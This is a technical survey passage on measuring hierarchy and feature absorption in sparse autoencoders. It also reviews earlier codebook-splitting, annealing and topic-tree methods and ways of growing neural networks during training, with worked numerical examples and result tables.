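The corgi latent fires on four photographs, and the dog latent fires on three of those, so activation implication for this link is 0.75. The dog latent is at least as strong as the corgi latent on two of the three, so dominance is 0.67. The dog latent fires on five photographs in total, and a breed latent also fires on four of them, so refinement frequency is 0.8.

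To compute the conditional correlation, we compare the dog latent with the stronger breed latent on photographs 1 to 5. The dog values are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 0, while the breed values are 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6. The rankings are exactly opposite, so the rank correlation is −1.

### Soft absorption

Photograph 5 is an ordinary case of absorption, because the dog latent does not fire on a corgi. Photographs 1 to 4 show what Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption, which activation coverage does not detect. The dog latent still fires, but it weakens as the breed latent gets stronger.

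Both forms can have the same cause. Suppose an input is $p + sc$, where $s$ is how strongly the photograph shows a corgi, and the corgi latent's direction has become $c + 0.25p$. Exact reconstruction then requires a value of $s$ for the corgi latent and $1 - 0.25s$ for the dog latent. As $s$ rises from 1 to 2 to 4, the dog latent falls from 0.75 to 0.5 to 0. TopK limits the number of active latents, not their values, so it does not discourage this arrangement. Once the dog latent reaches zero, another latent can be active in its place.

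A dictionary without absorption can also score badly on some of these measures. If a corgi is $p + 3c$, clean latents have the values 1 for "dog" and 3 for "corgi", which violates dominance. Grandien and colleagues accept such violations for individual inputs, such as a photograph that shows an egg clearly but gives less evidence that the egg came from a chicken. If the dog value is the same for every corgi, its correlation with the corgi value can't be positive. A clearly negative correlation is therefore better evidence of soft absorption than low dominance.

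### Six kinds of SAE compared

Grandien and colleagues trained six kinds of SAE on images that CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4 had converted into vectors. Each SAE had about 6,100 latents. Most of the designs don't store links, so the researchers built graphs using Wittenmayer and colleagues' weighted coverage, with a threshold of 0.9. They then removed latents with very many children and small isolated groups. The exception was Muchane and colleagues' design, H-SAE, which has a small SAE under each general latent and therefore a tree of its own. These are the averages for CLIP over three training runs:

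| SAE | Latents in the graph | Deepest level | Latents at level 3 or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 3.7 | 80 |
| Different sparsity penalty for each block | 974 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Nested prefixes | 1,012 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Nested numbers of active latents | 3,341 | 5.7 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | none | 0 |

The designs produced hierarchies with about two levels, except for the SAE with nested numbers of active latents. The plain TopK SAE did surprisingly well. A third of its latents were in the graph, its children were mostly more specific than their parents, and siblings were similar, so some hierarchy appears without special training. But the strengths of its parents and children were inconsistent, and its parents often fired without any of their children.

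Nesting the number of active latents gave the deepest graph and generally better firing patterns than nesting prefixes. The earlier argument that nesting this number encourages absorption doesn't apply here, because it assumed a level at which only one latent can fire. The smallest level here allowed 64, so a dog latent and a corgi latent could fire together at every level.

However, the depth of this graph may be partly misleading. Specificity increased clearly between the first and second levels but hardly changed below that. Each of about 1,700 latents had a sibling that fired with it on more than half of the inputs where either fired. Some of the deeper levels may therefore consist of near-copies rather than finer concepts.

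The prefix-nested SAE had few parent-child links, and the child in a link was about as likely to be less specific than its parent as more specific. Grandien and colleagues suggest that its latents fired together mainly when they were all rather abstract. They trained this SAE without the usual extra loss against dead latents, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

H-SAE's parents fired consistently with their children, as its structure requires, but the tree had little semantic order. In nearly all of its links, the child was less specific than the parent. For example, one general latent responded to kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection with either, and one showed no recognisable concept. Muchane and colleagues gave examples of sensible sublatents in a language model, so the problem may be less severe for text.

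Soft absorption occurred in every SAE that had a graph. The average conditional correlation was positive, but each design had many parents that became weaker as their children became stronger. The main differences between designs were similar across all three image models, which suggests that the differences come more from the training methods than from the models.

The way the researchers built the graphs also affects these results. If a dog latent fails to fire on most corgis, the link between the dog and corgi latents never enters the graph, so it can't lower the average implication score. A small graph may therefore be a sign of absorption. Matching pursuit had no graph for CLIP because its latents rarely fire together, but they may still represent related concepts. A different similarity measure did produce a graph for it, but the child was more specific than its parent in only 3% of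 the links. Changing the coverage threshold altered the size of the other graphs but mostly didn't change how the designs compared.

All of these data are visual, and an image model's hierarchy can differ from human categories. In CLIP, a latent for "pool" had children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. CLIP learned from captions, so it relates these things through a shared word. No taxonomy would group them, but the link may accurately describe CLIP. Testing whether a hierarchy matches human categories is therefore separate from testing whether it matches the network.

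### Testing against known features

With synthetic data, researchers know the true features and can check whether an SAE recovers them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated data from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more frequent than others. Four kinds of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features, and the other three, including a prefix-nested one, recovered 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were frequent ones. In a hierarchy, a child is never more frequent than its parent, so an SAE that misses rare features would tend to miss the finer levels. However, the test data had no hierarchy and packed the features unusually tightly.

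Real data with known categories avoid the second problem. Peng and colleagues tested whether latents matched letter prefixes, places and biological species at several levels. On average, dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 latents gave the best match at every level. With 512 latents, a single latent covered at least 88% of the test cases for each of the prefixes "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048, the broadest latent covered all the "ah" cases but only 24–39% of the cases for each of the other three. With 131,072, a general "a" latent reappeared, covering at least 93% of the cases for each prefix.

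Overly strict sparsity seems to be the main reason that medium-sized dictionaries lost general concepts that larger ones recovered. The larger SAEs also had more active latents per input, 128 at the largest size compared with 32 at the smallest. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 at every size, the drop at medium sizes disappeared. Comparisons between hierarchies of different sizes therefore need to take sparsity into account.

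### Random baselines and repeated training

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on networks with random weights can get interpretability scores close to those for trained networks. A good score alone therefore doesn't show that the network has learned anything, so a hierarchy test should also apply the same graph-building method to a random network.

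Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE. Their partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 for detecting concepts, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This still allows a learned component, perpendicular to the starting direction, up to 0.6 times as long as the whole direction. The result shows that such scores can't confirm that an SAE has found the network's own features, but it doesn't show that training is useless.

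The links in a learned hierarchy should also be compared with random ones. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied families made up of a parent word, such as "fruit", and its children, such as "apple", "banana" and "pear". They derived a prediction of how strongly an SAE should favour a family's shared direction over those of its members. Their preregistered test failed because the correlation had the wrong sign, and it mostly reflected family size. They then developed another measure on 50 families and finalised it before testing it on new ones. On the new families, the correlations had the predicted sign, at −0.61 in one layer and −0.91 in another. They also replaced the children with words from other families 500 times, and no replacement gave an equally strong result. This control shows that the result depends on the real families, though the evidence covers only one small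 language model.

Retraining an SAE with a different random seed tests whether its latents are stable. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of latents recurred between seeds for an SAE with 131,000 latents. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. Many latents recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller group recurred in almost none.

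The unstable latents fired less than half as often as the stable ones and contributed much less to the reconstruction. But together they covered similar subspaces in each run, which suggests that the SAEs divided the same region in different ways. One run might divide dogs by breed, for example, and another by age and size. The general concept would then reappear across runs without the same children. Grandien and colleagues' graphs had similar sizes across three seeds, but this doesn't show they contained the same links.

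### Causal tests

To test whether the network uses a hierarchy, which firing patterns can't show, researchers can change an activation along a latent's direction and measure the effect on the output. Adding a clean "dog" direction should make dog words more likely in general, while adding what distinguishes a corgi should make corgi words more likely relative to words for other dogs.

Zhang and colleagues added family directions to the activations of a small Pythia model. Adding the parent direction raised the score of the correct category word relative to alternatives by a median of 0.052. Reversing the direction lowered it by 0.047, and a random direction had almost no effect. But adding a child's direction also raised the score by 0.052. The model therefore uses something that the family shares, but the test doesn't identify a separate parent feature. To identify one, the researchers would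 need to remove the shared part from the child's direction and test the two parts separately.

Causal tests need random baselines too. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, partly random SAEs scored 0.73 for targeted changes to a model's answers, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs.

### Is a tree the right shape?

Grandien and colleagues' graphs allow a latent to have several parents, unlike a tree. Judging from the numbers of links and latents for CLIP, each child has an average of 1.5 parents in the TopK SAE and 2.1 in the SAE with nested numbers of active latents. Keeping only one parent for each child would remove 35% of the links in the TopK graph and 52% in the other graph.

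Some of these extra parents may be real, as in the earlier example of "police dog", but duplicate latents can also produce them. If a dictionary has two nearly identical dog latents, every breed latent will seem to have two parents. Merging latents that almost always fire together, and then recounting the parents, would help separate these cases.

A graph could allow many extra false links. A dictionary of 6,144 latents has about 37.7 million possible parent–child pairs. If one pair in 10,000 passed the coverage threshold by chance, about 3,800 links would be false, more than the 3,011 links in the entire TopK graph. Shuffling each latent's values across the inputs and rebuilding the graph would estimate how many links arise from firing frequency alone.

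## How did earlier methods grow codebooks and trees?

Researchers were growing models from coarse to fine long before sparse autoencoders (SAEs) existed. Engineers compressed speech and images with codebooks, which are lists of prototypes. They represented each input by its nearest prototype, so a transmitter could send the prototype's number instead of the input. Later, researchers who analysed documents grew trees of topics. These methods offer several rules for when to add an entry and when to stop, but most assign each input to a single prototype or path, while an SAE describes each input with many latents at once.

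### Splitting every prototype in two

The best-known procedure comes from Linde, Buzo and Gray (1980), in *An Algorithm for Vector Quantizer Design*. With squared error, it works as follows:

1. Start with one prototype, the mean of the training data.
2. Replace each prototype $y$ with two slightly shifted copies, $y + e$ and $y - e$.
3. Assign every input to its nearest prototype, then move each prototype to the mean of its inputs. Repeat until the average error hardly falls any more.
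4. Go back to step 2, unless the codebook has reached the intended size or the error is acceptable.

Step 3 never increases the error, because it alternates between finding the best assignment for the current prototypes and finding the best prototypes for that assignment. In some of their experiments, Linde and colleagues stopped repeating it when the relative improvement fell below 0.1%.

Take the numbers 0, 2, 6, 12, 13, 14, 26 and 27, and let $e$ be 0.1. The table shows the codebook at the start and after each of two rounds of splitting.

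| Prototypes | Groups | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | All eight numbers | 88 |
| 5 and 20 | 0, 2, 6, 12 / 13, 14, 26, 27 | 31.75 |
| 1, 6, 13 and 26.5 | 0, 2 / 6 / 12, 13, 14 / 26, 27 | 0.56 |

The second round starts from 4.9, 5.1, 19.9 and 20.1. The first assignment produces the groups {0, 2}, {6, 12}, {13, 14} and {26, 27}, with means of 1, 9, 13.5 and 26.5. Because 12 is now closer to 13.5 than to 9, it changes groups, and the prototypes at 9 and 13.5 move to 6 and 13.

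The 12 has therefore moved from the lower branch to the upper one. Each prototype comes from one parent, but the groups don't form a strict tree, because refitting can correct an early split that turns out to be poor at a finer level. Luo and colleagues' linked SAEs also fitted better when the parents could keep changing during training.

Splitting every prototype is wasteful. In a third round, the prototype at 6 would be split in two even though its group contains only one number, so one of the new prototypes would have no inputs. Linde and colleagues suggest removing such a prototype or moving it to another group. Similarly, Tree SAE moves dead latents to parents with a high loss.

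The fixed shift $e$ also does not adapt to the shape of each group. Franti, Kaukoranta and Nevalainen (1997) compared several ways of splitting groups in *On the splitting method for vector quantization codebook generation*. The best method divided a group along its principal axis, the direction in which its members vary most.

### Splits caused by a falling temperature

Step 2 of Linde and colleagues' procedure doubles the codebook. Deterministic annealing, which dates from 1990, has no schedule of codebook sizes. Rose (1998) explains in *Deterministic Annealing for Clustering, Compression, Classification, Regression, and Related Optimization Problems* how the splits follow from the objective.

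The method assigns each input to all the prototypes with different probabilities:

$$p(j \mid x) = \frac{e^{-\lVert x - y_j\rVert^2 / T}}{\sum_k e^{-\lVert x - y_k\rVert^2 / T}}.$$

At a high temperature $T$, each input belongs to every prototype with almost equal probability. As $T$ approaches zero, each input belongs entirely to its nearest prototype. At each temperature, the method minimizes $D - TH$, where $D$ is the average squared distance and $H$ is the entropy, or randomness, of the assignments. It then lowers $T$ slightly and continues from the previous solution.

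At first, every prototype sits at the mean of the data, so even a codebook with a thousand prototypes has only one distinct position. To see when this changes, suppose that two prototypes sit at the mean of a one-dimensional cluster with variance $\sigma^2$, and we push them apart to $+a$ and $-a$. Measuring $x$ from the mean, the probability of assigning $x$ to the upper prototype is approximately

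$$p(+ \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a x}{T}.$$

The next refit moves that prototype to the weighted mean of the inputs, which is $2\sigma^2 a / T$. Each refit therefore multiplies the separation by $2\sigma^2/T$. The prototypes drift back together if $T$ is above $2\sigma^2$, but they move apart and split the cluster if $T$ is below it.

With more dimensions, the same calculation applies along each eigenvector of the cluster's covariance matrix, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ takes the place of $\sigma^2$. The first split therefore occurs at

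$$T_c = 2\lambda_{\max},$$

along the axis with the largest eigenvalue. For a cluster with eigenvalues 4 and 1, each refit at $T = 10$ multiplies a small separation by 0.8 along the long axis and by 0.2 along the short one, so the cluster stays whole. The factor for the long axis reaches 1 at $T = 8$, while the factor for the short axis is still only 0.25. The cluster splits there, along the long axis.

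The factor of two comes from the definition of temperature in the assignment rule. *K-Means as the Zero-Temperature Limit of Normalized RBF Assignments* (2026) defines the temperature as $2\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the width of the assignment function, so the threshold becomes $\sigma^2 = \lambda_{\max}$. A cluster therefore splits when it is wider than the assignment function along some axis.

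Each new cluster has its own covariance matrix and its own critical temperature. If both halves of the example keep a variance of 1 along the short axis and have a smaller variance along the long axis, they split along the short axis at $T = 2$. Because the covariance matrices of later clusters depend on the soft assignments, Rose's thesis, *Deterministic annealing, clustering, and optimization*, gives the critical temperature exactly for the first split but only approximately for later ones.

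An implementation can keep two prototypes at each distinct position, rather than storing a thousand, and nudge them apart at every temperature. The two merge again above the critical temperature and separate below it. *Online Deterministic Annealing for Classification and Clustering* (2021) and *Multi-Resolution Online Deterministic Annealing* (2022) also detect splits this way.

In Rose's algorithm, the researcher sets a maximum number of prototypes and a minimum temperature. Clusters stop splitting at the maximum number, and training ends at the minimum temperature with a final pass that assigns each input to one prototype. The data can also suggest a stopping point. In an example with six round clusters of equal variance, the codebook grew to six prototypes and then split into many more at once, because a round cluster has no preferred direction in which to split. *Cascade of Phase Transitions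 for Multi-Scale Clustering* (2020) looks for this point by tracking the largest variance within each group. If that variance is larger than the temperature allows, the prototypes are probably dividing up random variation within a real cluster.

Annealing also tends to find better codebooks. On data from six clusters of different sizes and variances, Rose ran the assign-and-refit procedure from 25 random starting points. The best run had an error of 6.4, and 80% of the runs ended at 12.5. Deterministic annealing reached 5.7, and its result doesn't depend on the starting point. The comparison used random starts, so it doesn't show how much annealing improves on a codebook grown by splitting.

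Of the methods in this section, deterministic annealing gives the clearest reason for a coarse-to-fine order. It splits clusters first along the directions with more variance, much as Saxe and colleagues' linear network learns modes with larger singular values first. In both cases, the distinction learned first is the strongest, but not necessarily the most general.

### Adding detail where the error is high

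A self-organising map is a codebook whose prototypes, called units, sit on a grid. For each input, training moves the nearest unit and its neighbours on the grid towards that input, so neighbouring units come to represent similar inputs. Dittenbach, Merkl and Rauber, in *The Growing Hierarchical Self-Organizing Map*, start with one unit at the mean of the data and a small map beneath it, with perhaps two rows and two columns. The structure then grows in two ways:

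- **Within a map:** after a fixed number of training steps, the method finds the unit with the largest error and its most dissimilar neighbour, and inserts a row or column of units between them. This continues until the map's average error per unit falls to a fraction $t_1$ of the error of the unit above it.
- **Below a map:** if a unit's error is still above a fraction $t_2$ of the original single unit's error, the method opens a new map beneath it, trained on that unit's inputs.

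Suppose the original error is 100, $t_1$ is 0.3 and $t_2$ is 0.1. The first map grows until its average error is 30. A unit with an error of 8 needs no further detail, but a unit with an error of 40 gets its own map, which grows until its average error is 12. Any unit on that map with an error above 10 gets its own map at the next level. Growth ends when no unit has an error above 10, so some branches may be much deeper than others. A smaller $t_1$ produces larger maps and fewer levels.

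Dittenbach and colleagues applied the method to 245 country descriptions from the CIA World Factbook. The first map grew to five rows by five columns, with Latin American countries in one corner and African countries in another. A map beneath it placed Argentina, Chile and Uruguay on one unit and El Salvador, Nicaragua and Honduras on another. These groups are sensible, but they didn't test whether a growing map produced better groups than a map of fixed size.

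A unit's error is summed over all its inputs, so a unit with many similar inputs can receive more detail than one with a few very different inputs. The levels also separate the data more rigidly than repeated splitting does, because a new map receives only the inputs of the unit above it. An input on the wrong branch, like the 12 in the earlier example, can't move to a better prototype on another branch.

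### Leaving the shape of the tree to the data

Blei, Griffiths and Jordan (2007), in *The nested Chinese restaurant process and Bayesian nonparametric inference of topic hierarchies*, replace error thresholds with a probability distribution over trees. It builds on a simpler process for forming groups, in which customers enter a restaurant with unlimited tables. The $n$th customer chooses

$$\text{occupied table } i \text{ with probability } \frac{n_i}{\gamma + n - 1}, \qquad \text{a new table with probability } \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + n - 1},$$

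where $n_i$ is the number of people already at table $i$. If ten customers occupy three tables in groups of six, three and one, and $\gamma$ is 1, the next customer joins them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 1/11, and starts a new table with probability 1/11. Large groups tend to grow, but a new one is always possible.

In the nested version, each table leads to another restaurant. A customer who chooses a table at every level follows a path down a tree. In the model of Blei and colleagues, the customers are documents, and each point on a path has a topic, which is a list of probabilities for words. A document draws its words from all the topics on its path. A document about corgis might use one topic shared by every document, one about dogs and one about corgis.

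This arrangement places general topics near the top. Every document's path includes the root, so the root's topic fits the corpus best if it contains words that all documents use. Lower topics each cover fewer documents and can be more specialised. In a tree learned from 536 abstracts from a computer science journal, the root contained words such as "the" and "of". Topics such as databases and networking appeared below it, and narrower subjects below those. The tree had 25 topics in three levels, and the researchers fixed that depth for these examples.

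The method repeatedly samples a new path for each document and a new level for each word, given all the other assignments. A document can start a new branch, and a branch disappears when no document uses it. There is no rule for stopping growth. For the journal abstracts, Blei and colleagues ran 10,000 rounds and discarded the first 2,000 when assessing whether the sampler had settled. They took the most probable state as the best estimate of the tree.

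The tree depends on the model's settings as well as the data. A larger $\gamma$ makes new branches more likely, and a second setting, which favours topics with fewer common words, also increases the number of topics. For a collection of 12,913 abstracts, Blei and colleagues lowered $\gamma$ to keep the tree at a reasonable size.

In a test where the tree's depth was not fixed, the tree model predicted unseen abstracts better than a flat topic model with a similar number of topics, around 140. Blei and colleagues expect the flat model to do better on large collections, because it can combine any topics, while their tree limits each document to one path. A strict one-path rule would limit an SAE in the same way, since a text can be about dogs and written in French.

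### Requiring the parent when the child is active

Sparse coding, an older relative of the SAE, allows such combinations. It finds the values of its dictionary directions by solving an optimization problem for each input instead of using an encoder. *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding* (Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues, 2010) arranges the directions in a tree and lets a direction be active only if all its ancestors are active.

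They encourage this with a penalty on groups:

$$\Omega(\alpha) = \sum_{g} \omega_g \lVert \alpha_g \rVert.$$

Here $\alpha$ contains the values of all the directions, and each group $g$ consists of one direction and all its descendants. The norm can be the largest absolute value in the group, and the weights $\omega_g$ can all be 1. Setting a parent's group to zero removes the whole branch, but a child can be removed without removing its parent.

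This tree penalty can reverse the incentive for absorption, which arises because the merged direction has a lower L1 penalty on a corgi (1.41 instead of 2). If "corgi" is a child of "dog", the tree penalty for separate directions is $\max(1, 1) + 1 = 2$. With the merged direction in the corgi position, 1.41 counts in both groups, so the penalty is 2.83. The merged direction regains the lower penalty only if it moves out of the dog branch. Tree SAE leaves the same loophole at its root.

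To test the method, Jenatton and colleagues removed pixels from small image patches and reconstructed them with either a tree or a flat dictionary of the same size. The tree reduced the mean squared error from 0.193 to 0.186 with half the pixels missing, and from 0.721 to 0.659 with 90% missing. A tree therefore helps most when the input contains little information. In an example dictionary, smooth patterns often appeared near the root and fine ones near the leaves, although all the directions were learned together.

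The tree never grows, so the only stopping rule is the ordinary one of ending training when the loss hardly changes. Jenatton and colleagues compared 21 tree shapes on separate validation data, and note that the method can't choose the dictionary's size or the tree's shape automatically. They also warn that requiring all values to be zero or positive, as SAEs do, can set a parent to zero while its child stays active. An SAE would therefore need a gate like Tree SAE's to guarantee that a child is active only when its parent is.

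### What carries over to sparse autoencoders

Splitting works well for codebooks because each input has only one prototype. If we split one prototype and fit the new ones only to its inputs, the error on all other inputs stays the same, so we can judge each split separately.

An SAE's latents depend on one another. Suppose a TopK SAE with $k = 2$ processes a French text about a corgi, and its dog and French latents fire with values of 3 and 1. If we add a corgi latent with a value of 1.5 on this input, the SAE keeps "dog" and "corgi" and drops "French", even though the French latent itself has not changed. Any latent that fires alongside the new one may need further training.

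Even copying a latent is harder than copying a prototype. Two nearly identical latents fire on the same inputs and together contribute twice as much as the original, whereas nearly identical prototypes divide their inputs between them. A similar problem arises when researchers split a neuron inside a network.

Splitting a codebook entry also removes the parent. After the prototype at 5 is split into prototypes at 1 and 6, it remains only in the earlier codebook. Feature splitting is the equivalent in an SAE. The topic tree and tree-structured sparse coding are better models for a growing dictionary because they keep the parent active and use the child only for what it adds to the parent.

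The rules for where to add detail carry over more easily, but they can lead us to add the wrong feature. As in deterministic annealing, we could take the inputs on which the dog latent fires and find the direction in which their residuals vary most. If a quarter of these inputs are about corgis and the dictionary has no corgi latent, the residuals have a variance of 0.19 along $c$. But if half of the inputs are in French and the dictionary also lacks a French latent of strength 1, the variance along the French direction is 0.25, so the test would add "French" as a child of "dog". Comparing these residuals with those on inputs without dogs would help detect this mistake.

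Gradually lowering the L1 penalty might act like lowering the temperature. With the loss used earlier, a latent with a fixed direction of length 1 stays at zero until the penalty $\lambda$ falls below twice its feature's strength. A feature of strength 3 would therefore appear at $\lambda = 6$ and one of strength 1 at $\lambda = 2$. Strong features would appear before weak ones, whether or not the strong ones were more general. Lowering the penalty also wouldn't remove the incentive for absorption.

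*A Tree-based Dictionary Learning Framework* (2019) separates growing the dictionary from sparse coding. It sorts the training data into a binary tree of clusters, then uses the tree to construct the dictionary's directions. New directions therefore can't disturb the old ones, but the directions also can't adapt to how inputs combine them.

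## How can a network be enlarged without losing what it has learned?

Adding a prototype to a codebook affects only nearby inputs, but a network's units (neurons) process every input together, so a badly chosen new unit can spoil predictions that were already good. Researchers avoid this by keeping the old units fixed while training the new ones, or by adding units without changing the network's output. Most of them want to train large networks with less computation, not to make a network learn general concepts before specific ones.

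### Training new units on the remaining error

Fahlman and Lebiere (1990), in *The Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture*, blamed slow training partly on the fact that all the weights change at once, so each unit has to adapt to others that are also changing. Their method adds units one at a time:

1. Connect the inputs directly to the outputs, and train these connections until the error stops falling.
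2. Create several candidate units, which receive the inputs and the values of all existing units but don't yet affect the outputs.
3. Train each candidate's incoming weights so that its value follows the remaining error as closely as possible.
4. Install the best candidate, freeze its incoming weights permanently, and retrain all the connections to the outputs.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the error is small enough.

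The score that each candidate maximizes in step 3 is

$$C = \sum_o \Big|\sum_p (V_p - \bar{V})(E_{p,o} - \bar{E}_o)\Big|,$$

where $V_p$ is the candidate's value on example $p$, $E_{p,o}$ is the error at output $o$, and the bars mark averages. If a candidate's value rises and falls with the error, a suitable outgoing weight can cancel part of that error. The sign of the correlation doesn't matter, because the outgoing weight can be negative.

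Fahlman and Lebiere tested the method by training networks to tell apart two interlocking spirals made up of 194 points. All 100 runs succeeded, averaging 15 hidden units and 1,700 passes through the data. Ordinary training of a fixed network with 15 hidden units had needed 20,000 passes and about 50 times as much computation. The problem is very small, but the result shows how much computation growing a network can save when old units never need retraining.

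### Copying a unit

*Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) enlarges a network by copying its units. Each copy keeps the original's incoming weights, and its outgoing weights are the original's divided by the number of copies. The larger network therefore computes the same function as the smaller one.

A layer with two units, $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2)$, might have the output $y = 3h_1 + 2h_2$. For the input (2, 1), the units equal 1 and 4, so the output is 11. If we copy $h_2$ and give each copy an outgoing weight of 1, the output is 3 + 4 + 4, which is still 11.

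However, the copies stay identical during training. Suppose the correct output is 10 and the loss is half the squared error. The gradient for a copy's incoming weights is the error (1) times its outgoing weight times the input, which is (2, 1) for both copies. The gradient for each outgoing weight is the error times the copy's value, which is 4 for both. Every training step therefore changes both copies in the same way, so the extra unit gives the network no new ability.

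If the copies have unequal outgoing weights, they receive different gradients and move apart. With weights of 1.5 and 0.5, for example, the output is still 11, but the gradients for the incoming weights are (3, 1.5) and (1, 0.5). This works less well with Adam, a common optimizer that divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, which cancels most of the difference. Chen and colleagues instead add a little random noise to the copies, unless training already includes something like dropout, which switches units off at random.

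Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *μpscaling Small Models* that, for nearly all standard architectures, a large network made from exact copies follows the small network's path at every step of training if the learning rates are suitably adjusted. Noise added to the copies therefore has to be large enough to help them separate but small enough to preserve what the network knows. Ma and colleagues derive how the noise and learning rate should change with width, so that researchers can tune both on a small network.

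In Chen and colleagues' experiment, an image classifier started with about 30% of the usual weights in most layers. After they widened it to the standard size, it reached the same accuracy as a network trained at that size from the start, but sooner. They could also add a layer without changing the network's output by setting the new layer to pass its input on unchanged at first.

### Choosing where to grow

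Net2Net chooses the units to copy at random. Liu, Wu and Wang (2019), in *Splitting Steepest Descent for Growing Neural Architectures*, work out which units are worth splitting. They replace a unit $\sigma(\theta, x)$, where $\theta$ contains its weights, with two half-strength copies whose weights are $\theta + \epsilon v$ and $\theta - \epsilon v$. Because the copies move in opposite directions, their first-order effects cancel, and only the curvature of the unit's output matters. The splitting matrix measures this:

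$$S(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\Phi'(\sigma(\theta,x))\,\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}\,\sigma(\theta,x)\big], \qquad \Delta L \approx \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\,\lambda_{\min}.$$

Here $\Phi'$ is the rate at which the loss changes with the unit's output, and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $S$. If $\lambda_{\min}$ is negative, splitting the unit along the corresponding eigenvector reduces the loss.

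For example, suppose a unit's output is a bump, $e^{-(x-\theta)^2/2}$, and the target is the average of two such bumps centred at −1 and 1. The best position for a single bump is 0. The second derivative of the loss there is 0.35, so moving the bump in either direction raises the loss and ordinary training stops. But the splitting matrix, here a single number, is −0.54, so replacing the bump with two half-height copies at −0.1 and 0.1 lowers the loss by about 0.0027. Further training can move the copies to −1 and 1, where the error is zero.

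The effects of splitting different units add up, so Liu and colleagues can compare units by their eigenvalues. They train the network until it stops improving, split the units with the most negative eigenvalues, and repeat. The formula needs a smooth activation function, because a ReLU's second derivative is zero everywhere except at its kink. *Steepest Descent Neural Architecture Optimization* (2020) notes that growth can also stop too early, since the loss may still be high when no unit has a negative eigenvalue left. It allows copies with negative weights as a remedy.

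Evci, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2022), in *GradMax*, add new units instead of splitting old ones. A new unit's incoming weights start at zero, so it has no effect on the output at first. Its outgoing weights $u$ are chosen to make the gradient for the incoming weights as large as possible:

$$\max_{\lVert u\rVert \le c}\ \lVert u^\top G\rVert^2, \qquad G = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\,h^\top\Big],$$

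where $h$ contains the values in the layer below the new unit and $z$ contains the inputs to the layer above. The solution is the leading left singular vector of $G$, scaled to length $c$. If $G$ is diagonal with entries 3 and 1, and $c$ is 1, the best choice is $u = (1, 0)$, which gives a gradient of length 3. The choice $u = (0, 1)$ gives only 1.

A larger gradient means faster learning at first but doesn't guarantee a better final network. The table shows test accuracy for image classifiers trained for the same number of steps.

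| Dataset | Small throughout | Grown with random units | Grown with GradMax | Full size throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.9% | 90.6% | 91.1% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.7% | 66.7% | 66.8% | 69.3% |
| ImageNet | 55.0% | 66.9% | 68.6% | 70.8% |

GradMax did slightly better than adding random units, but every grown network did worse than one that was full size from the start. The grown networks used less compute.

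### Savings in large models

Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times the number of training steps. If a model has size $N_{\text{small}}$ for the first $\tau$ of $T$ steps and size $N_{\text{large}}$ afterwards, growth saves a share of

$$\frac{\tau}{T}\left(1 - \frac{N_{\text{small}}}{N_{\text{large}}}\right).$$

Growing very early saves almost nothing, while growing late leaves little time to train the new units.

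Most work on enlarging language models adds layers. In progressive stacking (2019), a researcher trains a shallow transformer, stacks a copy on top of it, and continues training. *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning* (2024) contrasts this with gradual stacking, which copies only the last few layers at each step, so depth increases by equal amounts instead of doubling. *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion* (2025) starts with one layer or none, and reports that this substantially reduces training compute for models with up to 7 billion parameters.

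The largest recent example is *InfiX-V1* (2026), a mixture-of-experts language model with 209 billion parameters. Each layer contains many small networks (experts), and each token uses only a few of them. Its developers enlarged the model four times during training, first by using more experts per token, then by stacking layers, then by copying the busiest experts with added noise, and finally by using more experts per token again.

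Separate experiments on smaller models compared stacking with training at full size. At a given compute $C$, the fitted losses were $2.394\,C^{-0.0597}$ with stacking and $2.426\,C^{-0.0597}$ without it. Stacking lowered the loss by only 1.3%, but because loss falls slowly with compute, it reached the same loss with about 20% less compute. Adding layers improved average benchmark scores by 4.8 points, compared with 0.7 for adding experts. The mix of training data also changed while the 209-billion-parameter model was being trained, so its results don't isolate the effect of growth.

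In *SPARKLING*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) doubled the width of a mixture-of-experts model halfway through training on 200 billion tokens, and compared it with a model that had the final width from the start. They widened the experts, the main hidden vector, or both.

| Part widened | Compute saved | Final loss, grown | Final loss, full size | Average score, grown | Average score, full size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
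| Experts | 20% | 2.315 | 2.310 | 60.3 | 59.6 |
| Hidden vector | 25% | 2.293 | 2.280 | 61.1 | 60.5 |
| Both | 35% | 2.242 | 2.223 | 62.6 | 60.9 |

When Yu and colleagues gave both kinds of model the same number of tokens, the grown models had slightly higher losses but better average scores on 12 tests. More than half of the improvement in each average comes from a single arithmetic test, so the scores are weak evidence that growth produces better models in general. When both kinds had the same compute instead, the grown models had lower losses.

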